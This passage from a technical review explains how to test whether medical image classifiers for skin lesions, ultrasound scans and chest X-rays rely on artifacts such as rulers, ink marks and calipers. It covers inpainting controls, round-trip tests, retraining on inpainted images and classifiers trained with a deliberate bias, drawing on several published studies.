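where c is the coverage in percent. It is tempting to take 0.05 as the artifact effect and the rest as fill error. But a long ruler may really influence the classifier more than a short one, and the line can't distinguish that from a growing fill error. The regression therefore needs the control fills as well:

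gap = a + bc + T(d + ec)

Here T is 1 for a removal and 0 for a control fill. At coverage c, the fill error is a + bc and the artifact effect is d + ec. The table uses a = 0, b = 0.005, d = 0.05 and e = 0, so the artifact effect is constant.

Now suppose the removal gaps were the same but every control fill had a gap of 0.01. The regression would give a = 0.01, b = 0, d = 0.04 and e = 0.005. The artifact effect would then be 0.05 at 2 percent coverage, 0.08 at 8 percent and 0.12 at 16 percent, so longer rulers really would matter more. The formula assumes straight lines, which the researcher should check against the bands, and it gives little information about coverages outside the range of the data.

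Nested masks provide another check within a single photograph. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used centred masks that covered 10, 50 and 100 percent of the box around an object. For a second collection without boxes, it used squares with sides of 117, 260 and 365 pixels, which cover about 5, 26 and 51 percent of a 512 by 512 image. These squares matched the average mask area of the first collection, but not the share of the object covered in each picture.

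In a removal test with nested masks, the smallest mask should cover the whole ruler and its shadow. Larger masks then add only skin, so the artifact effect stays fixed and any change in the gap comes from fill error. If doubling the mask's size raises the gap only from 0.12 to 0.13, size probably matters little for that photograph. If the gap rises to 0.20, the original 0.12 may also contain a large fill error.

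## Classifiers retrained on inpainted images

When a classifier relies on an artifact, one remedy is to erase the artifact from the training images by inpainting and retrain the classifier. The retrained classifier may have learned to recognise inpainted regions from thousands of training examples, so it needs different tests from the original.

### When only one class receives fills

In the skin images of Nauta and colleagues, only benign photographs contained coloured patches. Inpainting every patch puts a fill in 8,973 benign photographs and in no malignant ones. Every photograph with a fill is then benign, while about one in five of the others is malignant. The fill therefore predicts the label exactly as well as the patch did, and it becomes a new shortcut if the network can detect the trace it leaves.

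A test set made with the same inpainter can't show whether the retrained classifier relies on the fills. If a researcher erases the patches from benign test photographs and the classifier labels them benign, it may have judged the lesions correctly or recognised the fills.

The measured gap can also be misleading. In a hypothetical example, a classifier would give a benign lesion a malignancy score of 0.25 in a clean photograph, but it gives 0.05 when a patch is present and 0.05 when a fill replaces the patch. The artifact effect of −0.20 and the fill error of 0.20 cancel, so the measured gap is zero even though both the patch and the fill affect the classifier's score.

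Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove a related result for training sets that mix real and generated images. Let Y be the label, B the misleading feature and G the source of the image, real or generated. If different values of B dominate different classes in the real data, then no choice of added images can achieve

P(Y | B, G) = P(Y)

for every combination of B and G. The real images alone still have their original bias, whatever the researcher adds. A network that can distinguish the two sources can therefore learn one rule for real images and another for generated ones. Erasing every patch avoids this particular problem, because no real patches remain, but it ties the fill to the benign class instead.

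### The retrained skin classifier

Nauta and colleagues inpainted the patches in their training images and trained a second classifier of the same design. They then repeated the tests they had run on the original.

| Test | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches erased from benign images | Average absolute change in score | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| | Labels that flipped | 21.1% | 0.6% |
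| Patches pasted into malignant images | Average absolute change in score | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| | Labels that flipped | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Control fills | Sensitivity | 0.902 → 0.870 | 0.868 → 0.793 |
| | Specificity | 0.537 → 0.559 | 0.586 → 0.632 |

Retraining did not fully remove the shortcut. Pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion still flipped about 121 of 361 labels, and sensitivity on these images fell from 0.839 to 0.512. Inpainting the same areas had no comparable effect, so the patches themselves caused the drop. The results from erasing patches, taken alone, would suggest that retraining had removed the shortcut almost completely.

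The result surprised the researchers, since the retrained classifier had learned from images without patches. They suggest that its predictions are unreliable when an image contains an unfamiliar object. Another possibility is that coloured rims of some patches remained in the benign training images and the classifier learned to associate those colours with the benign class.

Pasting a patch changes the score by 0.206 on average, while erasing one changes it by only 0.044. The results of erasing patches are compatible with two explanations for this difference. The benign images may score so low without a patch that a patch can hardly lower the score further, whereas malignant images start with higher scores, which a patch can lower more. Alternatively, the fill may push the score towards "benign" as the patch did, as in the invented example above.

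### Did the classifier learn to recognise fills?

Control fills give more direct evidence on whether the retrained classifier learned to associate fills with the label "benign". They lowered its sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points, a net loss of about 37 detected cancers, compared with 3.2 points and about 16 cancers for the original classifier. Specificity rose by 4.6 points for the retrained classifier and 2.2 for the original. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if the retrained classifier had learned that association.

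Nauta and colleagues nevertheless saw little evidence that it had. Most scores barely changed, and the two classifiers' results looked broadly similar. They acknowledge that inpainting may replace one artifact with another, and that a more sophisticated classifier might learn to exploit the new one.

The data rule out a very strong reliance on fills in general. The retrained classifier labeled 99.3 percent of the benign images with erased patches as benign, but only 63.2 percent of the benign images with control fills. If a fill were enough to make the classifier label an image benign, the second figure would be much higher.

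A weaker reliance remains possible. The retrained classifier's sensitivity may have fallen more because it learned to use traces of the fill, or because more of its scores lay just above the threshold of 0.4. Comparing the average change in logits would make the result less dependent on the threshold. The comparison also uses only one classifier of each kind, and two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance. Training several of each would show how large such differences usually are.

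Control fills may also lack the trace that the classifier learned. A fill over a real patch can contain colour left over from the patch's rim, which is absent from a fill on plain skin. A classifier that had learned to detect this faint colour would still recognise the erased patches but would not respond to the control fills.

Nauta and colleagues retrained only the classifier's final layers, which may have limited what it could learn. It could use traces left by the inpainting only if the earlier layers already responded to them, whereas a network trained in full could develop new features to detect them.

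### Networks that learned the trace

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found clear evidence that models trained on inpainted everyday photographs can learn the traces inpainting leaves. They wanted to stop image models from guessing a person's gender from surrounding objects, so they used an inpainter to replace the people in the photographs with generated men and women. One training set combined the real photographs with inpainted versions that showed the other gender. Another contained only inpainted images, with a version of every scene for each gender.

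The test photographs showed 2.3 men for every woman. If the training photographs had the same ratio, about 70 percent of the inpainted people in the combined set were women, because each photograph of a man produced an inpainted woman. A network could therefore learn to associate inpainting with women.

To check for this, Hirota and colleagues inpainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph, which left the true ratio of men to women unchanged. A ResNet-50 trained on the combined set predicted 3.7 men per woman on the unedited photographs but only 1.5 after the inpainting. For Swin-T, a transformer, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6. When the same networks were trained only on inpainted images, the ratio hardly changed, going from 1.9 to 1.8 for ResNet-50 and from 2.1 to 2.0 for Swin-T. The networks therefore used the trace of inpainting mainly when it was informative about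 gender in the training data.

The association was much weaker here than in the skin images, where every inpainted image was benign. But the inpainted regions covered whole people, which probably made their trace easier to learn than that of a patch-sized fill.

Similar problems occur with fully generated medical images. *Synthetic Simplicity* (2024) reports that networks trained to identify the view in heart ultrasound scans used the difference between real and generated images instead of the anatomy. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that this risk grows with the share of generated images in the training set.

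*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* shows that a network can easily learn the trace a latent inpainter leaves. The researchers trained four networks to distinguish real photographs from inpainted ones, using either standard inpaintings or copies with the original pixels restored outside the mask.

| Network | Trained and tested on standard inpaintings | Trained on standard, tested on restored | Trained and tested on restored |
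|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.984 | 0.598 | 0.753 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.973 | 0.557 | 0.712 |
| EfficientNet | 0.952 | 0.567 | 0.672 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.819 | 0.603 | 0.630 |

Three of the four networks reached an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.98 on standard inpaintings after three or four passes through the training data. Training on a tenth of the data was enough to reach 0.921. On images with restored backgrounds, the same three networks reached only 0.67 to 0.75, even though they had trained on such images.

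Pixel restoration is even more important for training images than for a test on a frozen classifier, because without it, retraining can teach the network to recognise the altered noise of the whole background. But restoration doesn't hide the fill itself. An EfficientNet given only crops of the masked region reached an accuracy of 0.887.

Unlike these networks, a diagnostic classifier learns the trace only if it helps predict the diagnosis, as a trace that occurs only in benign images does.

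### Testing on scans without marks

The fetal ultrasound study by Mikolaj and colleagues avoids the circular test by using scans that never had text or calipers. Their first training set had 2,830 scans, all with these marks. Inpainting the marks left fills in every class, so a classifier couldn't identify the body part just from the presence of a fill, although it could still use the arrangement of the filled caliper marks.

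The researchers compared six ways of covering the marks. Four were simple: black boxes, random noise based on the surrounding pixels, Telea's method and bilinear interpolation. The other two were neural networks, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a U-Net, which redraws the whole scan. The table gives the percentage of test scans that the retrained classifiers identified correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

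| Training scans | Test scans with marks | Test scans without marks | External scans without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.0 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Black boxes | 96.3 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Noise | 95.8 | 92.9 | 80.6 |
| Telea | 96.7 | 93.8 | 80.8 |
| Interpolation | 96.1 | 93.7 | 80.3 |
| GAN | 95.9 | 92.7 | 80.4 |
| U-Net | 96.5 | 93.8 | 79.4 |

On the unmarked scans from the same database, accuracy rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Learned traces of inpainting can't explain this gain, because these scans contain no inpainted regions. Accuracy on marked scans didn't change significantly.

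Even covering the marks with black boxes helped, although the boxes show where the marks were. The result was about two points below the best, perhaps because the classifier learned to use the position of the boxes, and the clean scans had no boxes.

The simple fills did as well as the learned ones. Mikolaj and colleagues suggest that the neural networks were at a disadvantage because they redrew the entire scan, while the simple methods changed only the marked pixels. The researchers also trained the U-Net on scans they had cleaned by interpolation, so it was unlikely to outperform interpolation.

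The retrained classifier did no better on the external scans, which came from another country. Those scans had no marks, so a classifier that no longer relied on marks might have been expected to improve on them. Other differences from the training images may have mattered more. The external set included scans from the second trimester as well as the third, and 47 percent of its images belonged to the category "other", compared with 27 percent of the training images.

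In a second experiment, 23 percent of the training scans originally had no marks. Cleaning the rest again improved accuracy on the unmarked internal scans, from 87.4 percent to between 92.5 and 94.7 percent, but accuracy on the external scans fell from 84.7 percent to between 80.9 and 83.1 percent. The fall was statistically significant only for black boxes and the U-Net, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.011, and neither would meet the stricter threshold of 0.008 appropriate for six comparisons. The evidence of harm is weak, but the external data do not show a general benefit.

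Lin and colleagues also retrained their organ-outlining model on inpainted scans, and tested it on recordings in which a clinician adds marks to a frozen scan. Retraining raised the overlap between the outlines drawn before and after marking from 89 to 98 percent for the head and from 82 to 97 percent for the cervix. Neither frame was inpainted, so this is good evidence that the model relies less on the marks. But the overlap measures only consistency, and would also be high if the model drew the same wrong outline on both frames.

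### Safeguards

Fills should be equally common in the training images of every class. Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set if a classifier starts to use the fills. In their data, 46 percent of the benign images received a fill, so the same share of malignant images should too. The added masks should match real patches in shape and position but stay clear of the lesion, because a fill that covers malignant tissue would teach the classifier to ignore that tissue. Adding fills doesn't help against coloured rims, which would still occur only in benign images, so the masks also need checking by eye.

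Shetty and colleagues erased a randomly chosen object from each training photograph, which spread the inpainted regions across classes. They then tested the classifier on 1,071 unedited photographs of objects in unusual surroundings. Its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, rose from 0.50 to 0.54. A second version, trained specifically to rank edited images correctly, made fewer errors on edited images but reached only 0.52 on the unedited photographs. The order reversed with a smaller training set, so the difference may be due to chance, but success on edited images doesn't guarantee equal success on real ones.

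For testing, the researcher should erase the artifact with a different inpainter from the one used in training, because a network that has learned one inpainter's trace often fails to recognise another's. In the Inpainting Exchange study, an EfficientNet trained on a mixture of standard and restored images had an accuracy of 0.694 on restored images from the inpainters used in training, but only 0.586 on those from FLUX.1. If a retrained skin classifier gives low malignancy scores after erasure with the training inpainter and higher ones after erasure with another, it has probably learned to recognise the training inpainter's fills.

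The two inpainters should work differently, because similar ones may leave similar traces. A diffusion model's fill could be tested against skin copied from elsewhere, which is how *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) covers coloured patches. Control fills from both inpainters would show whether the new one simply produces skin that looks more malignant.

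Images that never contained artifacts provide a second test, which needs no inpainting. On Nauta and colleagues' images without patches, retraining raised specificity from 0.537 to 0.586 but lowered sensitivity from 0.902 to 0.868. The classifier became more likely to label images benign but hardly better at distinguishing the two classes.

Testing a retrained classifier on unedited images isn't enough to show whether it still relies on an artifact if those images have the same bias as the training set. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) added edited chest X-rays, including some with medical devices removed, to a classifier's training set. The classifier's accuracy in detecting fluid around the lungs rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on held-out X-rays. But the fluid often occurs together with medical devices in their data, so a classifier could score well on this test while still relying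 on the devices. A more informative test would include patients with fluid but no devices and healthy patients with devices.

Another option is to train on the two kinds of image in separate stages. Qraitem and colleagues first trained a network on generated images with a balanced mix of animals and backgrounds, then continued with real photographs. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of animal and background averaged 72.6 percent, compared with 59.5 percent when they used generated images to balance the real ones in a single training set. The skin classifier would train first on images that all contain fills, then on unedited photographs without patches. Within each stage, the presence of a fill would not help it predict the diagnosis.

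## Checking a removal against a known answer

Control fills show how a classifier reacts to inpainting, but not whether a procedure removes an artifact properly. To test that, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can add an artifact to a clean photograph and erase it again, photograph a mole before and after marking it, or train a classifier on data with a chosen bias and see whether the removal test detects the bias.

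### The round trip

The round trip starts from a clean photograph and has five steps.

1. Choose a photograph that never contained the artifact. This is x*.

2. Add a synthetic artifact to make x, and save its exact mask.

3. Erase the artifact with the procedure under test, including pixel restoration. This gives x'.

4. Compare x' with x* pixel by pixel, separately inside and outside the mask.

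5. Run the frozen classifier on all three images and calculate f(x*) − f(x').

The last step gives the fill error, which an ordinary removal test cannot measure because x* is unavailable. In an invented example, a classifier scores the clean photograph 0.40 for malignancy, the version with a ruler 0.52, and the version with the ruler erased 0.43. The artifact effect is 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, the measured gap is 0.52 − 0.43 = 0.09, and the fill error is 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03. The removal therefore recovers three quarters of the ruler's effect.

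The pixel comparison helps locate a fault. For example, if pixels far outside the mask have changed, the restoration step has failed. The scores show whether the fault matters to this classifier. A slightly wrong skin colour may have no effect, while a small error at the edge of a mole may change the diagnosis.

If the fill error over 200 photographs averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.06, an average gap over many similar photographs is accurate to within about 0.02, but the gap for a single photograph could easily be off by 0.12. The correlation between the measured gaps and the true artifact effects is a poor check on the fills, because f(x) appears in both quantities and they can correlate strongly even when the fills are poor.

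Running the round trip once with the exact mask and once with the usual detector's mask shows where the error comes from. Any error that remains with the exact mask comes from the inpainter, and any increase with the detected mask comes from the detector.

### Reversibility and its blind spot

The round trip is a version of a general test for programs that make counterfactual images. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three measures. Composition is how little an image changes when the program receives no change to make. Effectiveness is how reliably the requested change appears, as judged by a separate classifier or program. Reversibility is how closely the image returns to the original after a change and its opposite. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) calculates reversibility from the absolute pixel differences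 between the original and the returned image. If A adds the artifact and R removes it, this amounts to

average of |x* − R(A(x*))|

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns its input unchanged gets a perfect score for both composition and reversibility. A round trip can have the same problem if one model both adds and removes the artifact. If the model fails to draw a ruler and then changes nothing in the removal step, x' equals x* and the removal appears perfect. A separate program should therefore add the artifact, and an artifact detector or a person should confirm that it is visible in x and gone from x'.

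The order of the two edits also matters. If a researcher erased an opaque ruler from a real photograph and then pasted the same ruler back, the ruler would cover the whole fill, so the final picture would match the original however bad the fill was.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing changes made one at a time with the same changes made all at once. For a photograph with both hair and a ruler, a researcher could erase the hair first, the ruler first, or both together. If the classifier's score depends on the order, at least some of the fills are wrong. This check works on real contaminated photographs, but agreement doesn't prove that the fills are right.

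### Synthetic artifacts with exact masks

The simplest source of artifacts is other photographs. Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues transferred real hairs to images of clean skin. The hairs come with masks, in 84 patterns that each have a light, a brown and a dark version, so a researcher can change the hair's colour without changing its shape. Researchers have so far used the images to compare image quality, but they could also use them for a round trip with any skin classifier, adding the hair and then removing it.

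Pasted hair keeps the lighting of the photograph it came from. *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the skin and the artifact in one three-dimensional scene. Its simulator models the layers of skin, the blood vessels, the hair and a growing lesion. It calculates how light travels through the scene and renders an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It can add rulers, calibration charts, dark frames, extra hair and more prominent blood vessels. To get an exact mask of the artifact, it renders the scene again with the skin black and the artifact white.

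The researchers generated 48,642 images with masks, at about two minutes each, and used some of them to test inpainting on dark corners of different sizes. Telea's method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.46 decibels for tiny corners, 31.02 for small ones and 28.80 for medium ones. Navier–Stokes inpainting scored 0.3 to 0.4 decibels lower at each size. Earlier results on photographs of patients showed the same decline with size. The researchers did not run a diagnostic classifier on any of the images.

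The rendered images have no diagnosis labels because a rendered lesion has no biopsy result and doesn't represent a particular disease. A round trip doesn't need a diagnosis, since it compares the classifier's scores with each other. But a classifier trained on photographs may respond unusually to rendered skin, and the rendered images differ statistically from real ones. A fill error of 0.01 on rendered skin might therefore be much larger on a photograph.

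Sizikova and colleagues also used their image pairs to train a diffusion model that adds and removes artifacts by following written instructions. The model could add rulers, hair and charts to real photographs, so the round trip would use more realistic skin. But the edit doesn't come with an exact mask, and it may change pixels away from the artifact. The researcher would need to check the difference between the original and edited images, or copy only the added artifact onto the original.

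### Why success may not carry over to real artifacts

The same diffusion model learned to remove dark frames, blood vessels and hair from photographs of patients, but it did poorly on real rulers and calibration charts after training on synthetic ones. Sizikova and colleagues suspect that their synthetic rulers and charts still differ too much from real ones, although they rendered them in a scene rather than pasting them on.

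Simulated images differ from real dermoscopy images in ways that could affect this check. The simulator uses even, diffuse light, whereas a dermoscope has its own lamps and restricts the wavelengths. A real ruler can cast a shadow, reflect light onto the skin and press blood out of the tissue beside it. A mask that covers only the ruler leaves the shadow and the paler skin in the picture. Removing a synthetic ruler without these effects leaves no such traces, so the removal looks more successful than it would with a real ruler. Ink causes a similar problem when it spreads along fine lines in the skin and leaves a faint stain beyond the visible stroke.

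The simulator also places rulers and charts near the edge of the image, and only when the lesion is small, so successful removal in these images is weak evidence that inpainting can remove a ruler that touches a mole.

Synthetic marks are much closer to real ones in ultrasound, because the scanner's software draws the text and calipers on the finished picture. A copy with the same shape, colour and compression can be practically identical to a real mark. *Ultrasonic Image's Annotation Removal* (2023) placed common annotations at random on a small set of unmarked scans to train its removal program. For a round trip, the marks should go where clinicians put them, with calipers at the edges of an organ, because filling a hole there is harder than in uniform tissue.

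The starting scans must also never have had marks on them. Mikolaj and colleagues trained one of their networks by placing marks on scans from which they had already erased marks by interpolation. That was reasonable for training, but such a scan can't serve as x*, because a removal that reproduced the interpolation errors would score well.

### Moles photographed before and after marking

Photographing the same subject with and without a real artifact avoids the need for synthetic ones. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 moles (107 benign and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet, a surgical ink. They gave the pictures to a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They also cropped the marked photographs to the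 mole, which removed the ink without inpainting.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Benign moles labeled melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Every mole appeared both with and without ink, so a difference between patients can't explain the increase. Doctors' suspicions can't explain it either, because both benign moles and melanomas received the ink. The evidence on sensitivity is much weaker, since the change from 95.7 to 100 percent reflects a single melanoma.

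Cropping the marked images reduced the number of false alarms from 58 to 3. If cropping had only removed the ink, the number should have returned to about 17, as in the unmarked photographs. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the mole larger in the network's input, and these changes apparently helped with benign moles. Without the unmarked photographs, a researcher would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink, but comparing the marked and unmarked pairs shows a net increase of only 41. The measured gap in specificity was 51.4 percentage points, of which 38.3 came from the ink and 13.1 from the other effects of cropping.

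Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would measure the effect of cropping alone. A researcher could use the same kind of pair to test inpainting by erasing the ink from each marked photograph and comparing the network's score for the edited photograph with its score for the unmarked one.

Even a perfect fill wouldn't give identical scores, because the two photographs differ slightly in camera position, focus and pressure on the skin. Taking two photographs of each mole before marking it would show how much the score varies for these reasons. The small shifts also make a pixel comparison unreliable unless software first aligns the images.

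For hair, the equivalent would be photographs of the same skin before and after shaving, but no such collection seems to be available. Sizikova and colleagues list eight earlier datasets of skin artifacts. In six of them, hair is the only artifact, and these datasets either mark the hair in patients' photographs or add artificial hair. Shaving can also redden or scratch the skin, so the two photographs might differ in more than hair.

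### Scans saved with and without calipers

Ultrasound makes good pairs easy to collect, because a clinician can save a scan, add the calipers and save it again, so that both files show the same tissue at the same position. In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020) had clinicians add marks to 668 clean thyroid scans. The researchers tested programs that draw a box around each nodule, a lump in the gland. They counted a nodule as found if the predicted and true boxes had a Jaccard index of at least 0.3. The table gives the mean average precision, which is high when a program finds most nodules with few false alarms.

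| Training scans | Tested with marks | Same scans without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks left in place | 99.5 | 27.5 |
| Marks removed in Photoshop | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Marks inpainted by a neural network | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Some marks removed, others added at random | 98.6 | 76.2 |

The first program depended almost completely on the marks, which clinicians place at the edges of a nodule. Mixing in random marks reduced the dependence, but performance with and without marks still differed by 22 points. After training on inpainted scans, the program did about equally well on average with and without marks, although its results on individual scans could still differ.

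Yao and colleagues inpainted only training scans, but their pairs would also allow a strict test of removal. A researcher could erase the marks from the 668 marked copies and run the first program on the results. If the removal were perfect, the program would score 27.5, as it did on the clean scans. A much higher score would mean that the program still found the nodules from remnants of the marks or from the fills.

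Lin and colleagues had both clean frames, from the frozen recordings described earlier, and inpainted scans, but used them in separate tests. When they inpainted the marks in a set of test scans, the Dice score between their model's outlines and a doctor's fell from 77.0 to 70.9 percent for the head, 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix, 82.1 to 78.9 for the abdomen and 93.8 to 91.8 for the femur. The head and cervix were also the most affected in the recordings, but the sizes of the effects aren't comparable because one test measures accuracy and the other consistency. Erasing the marks from the last frame of each recording and comparing the model's outline with its outline of the first frame would check the inpainting directly.

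Some hospitals already have scans saved both with and without the artifact. In *Ovarian tumor diagnosis using deep convolutional neural networks*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 171 pairs of ovarian scans saved before and after calipers were added, and used them to train a network that removes the marks. Their best classifier sorted ovaries into five groups with 83.3 percent accuracy on cleaned scans, while a version trained and tested on marked scans reached 74.2 percent. Because the two classifiers were trained on different images, this comparison doesn't show how a frozen classifier's output changes when the marks are removed. Keeping some pairs out of the removal network's training set would have allowed that test.

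Comparing different scans with and without calipers is less informative than comparing two versions of the same scan. *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks* compared different scans for another ovarian classifier and found similar sensitivity (88.8 percent with calipers, 89.6 without) and specificity (79.1 and 82.4 percent). The study concludes that calipers play no significant role in the predictions. That is plausible, because about 80 percent of both benign and malignant images had calipers, so they offered little help in telling the two apart. But if one group of scans was harder to classify, that difference could still have hidden an effect.

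### Classifiers with a built-in bias

A removal test should also give larger results for classifiers that rely more on the artifact. Weng and colleagues checked this for FastDiME by training classifiers on data with three levels of bias, where the artifact appeared in 100, 75 or 50 percent of the positive images. At 50 percent, the artifact was unrelated to the label. The experiment included the ruler classifiers described at the start and others trained to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays with pacemakers or a pneumothorax in X-rays with chest drains.

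The bias had the intended effect. All three fully biased classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same complete bias, but on balanced images they reached only 0.58 for pacemakers, 0.65 for drains and 0.70 for rulers. The classifiers trained on balanced data scored almost the same on both kinds of test.

As with the rulers, Weng and colleagues erased or added the artifact in each image of the balanced test set. In the table, each change is the original score minus the edited score, so a classifier that uses the artifact as a sign of disease should have a positive average change after removal and a negative one after addition.

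| Artifact | Positive training images with artifact | Average absolute change | Average change after removal | Average change after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ruler | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
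| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The average absolute change puts all nine classifiers in the right order. But it stays above zero for the balanced ones, which random fill errors alone would cause. For rulers, the values of 0.10 and 0.09 barely differ. Weng and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so two networks trained on the same data might differ by as much.

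The signed changes again distinguish the classifiers better than the absolute changes do. For pacemakers, the average signed change after removal is 0.14 for the moderately biased classifier (75 percent) and −0.01 for the balanced one (50 percent), while the absolute changes are 0.15 and 0.12. For rulers, the signed averages are 0.01 and −0.04. If the balanced classifier's −0.04 is mostly fill error, subtracting it gives 0.05 for the moderately biased classifier and 0.19 for the fully biased one. Without this correction, the moderately biased classifier would appear to ignore rulers. The same correction for added rulers gives changes of 0.06 and 0.17 in the expected direction, so removal and addition agree well. They don't agree for pacemakers or drains, and the correction is rough because two classifiers can react differently to the same fill.

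Chest drains are the most worrying case. The fully biased classifier clearly relied on them, but erasing them lowered its score by only 0.04 on average, while adding them raised it by 0.22. A researcher who only erased drains could have missed a severe shortcut.

Incomplete removal is a likely reason. FastDiME's edits changed an artifact detector's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, but by much less for rulers and least for drains. The fully biased diagnostic classifiers' outputs also changed most after removal for pacemakers and least for drains. Three artifacts from three different tasks are too few to establish the connection, but checking by eye whether the drains are gone would test it.

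Training with a set bias establishes the correct order of the classifiers but not the correct size of each gap. Even the balanced classifiers may not have an artifact effect of exactly zero, since a pacemaker or drain can hide tissue that matters to the diagnosis. Running all three ruler classifiers on a round trip would provide those sizes, because f(x) − f(x*) could be calculated for each classifier. Adding training sets with 55, 60 and 65 percent would also show how small a bias the removal test can detect.
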